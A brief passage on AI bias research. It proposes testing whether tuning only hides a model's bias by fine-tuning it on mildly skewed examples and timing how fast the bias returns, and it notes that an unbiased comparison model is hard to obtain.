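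Researchers could fine-tune the model on a few mildly skewed examples and measure how quickly the bias reappears. If it reappears faster than it develops in a model that never had it, that would suggest that tuning had suppressed the bias without erasing it. Such a model would be hard to find, though, because most language models learn from similar text and pick up similar stereotypes.
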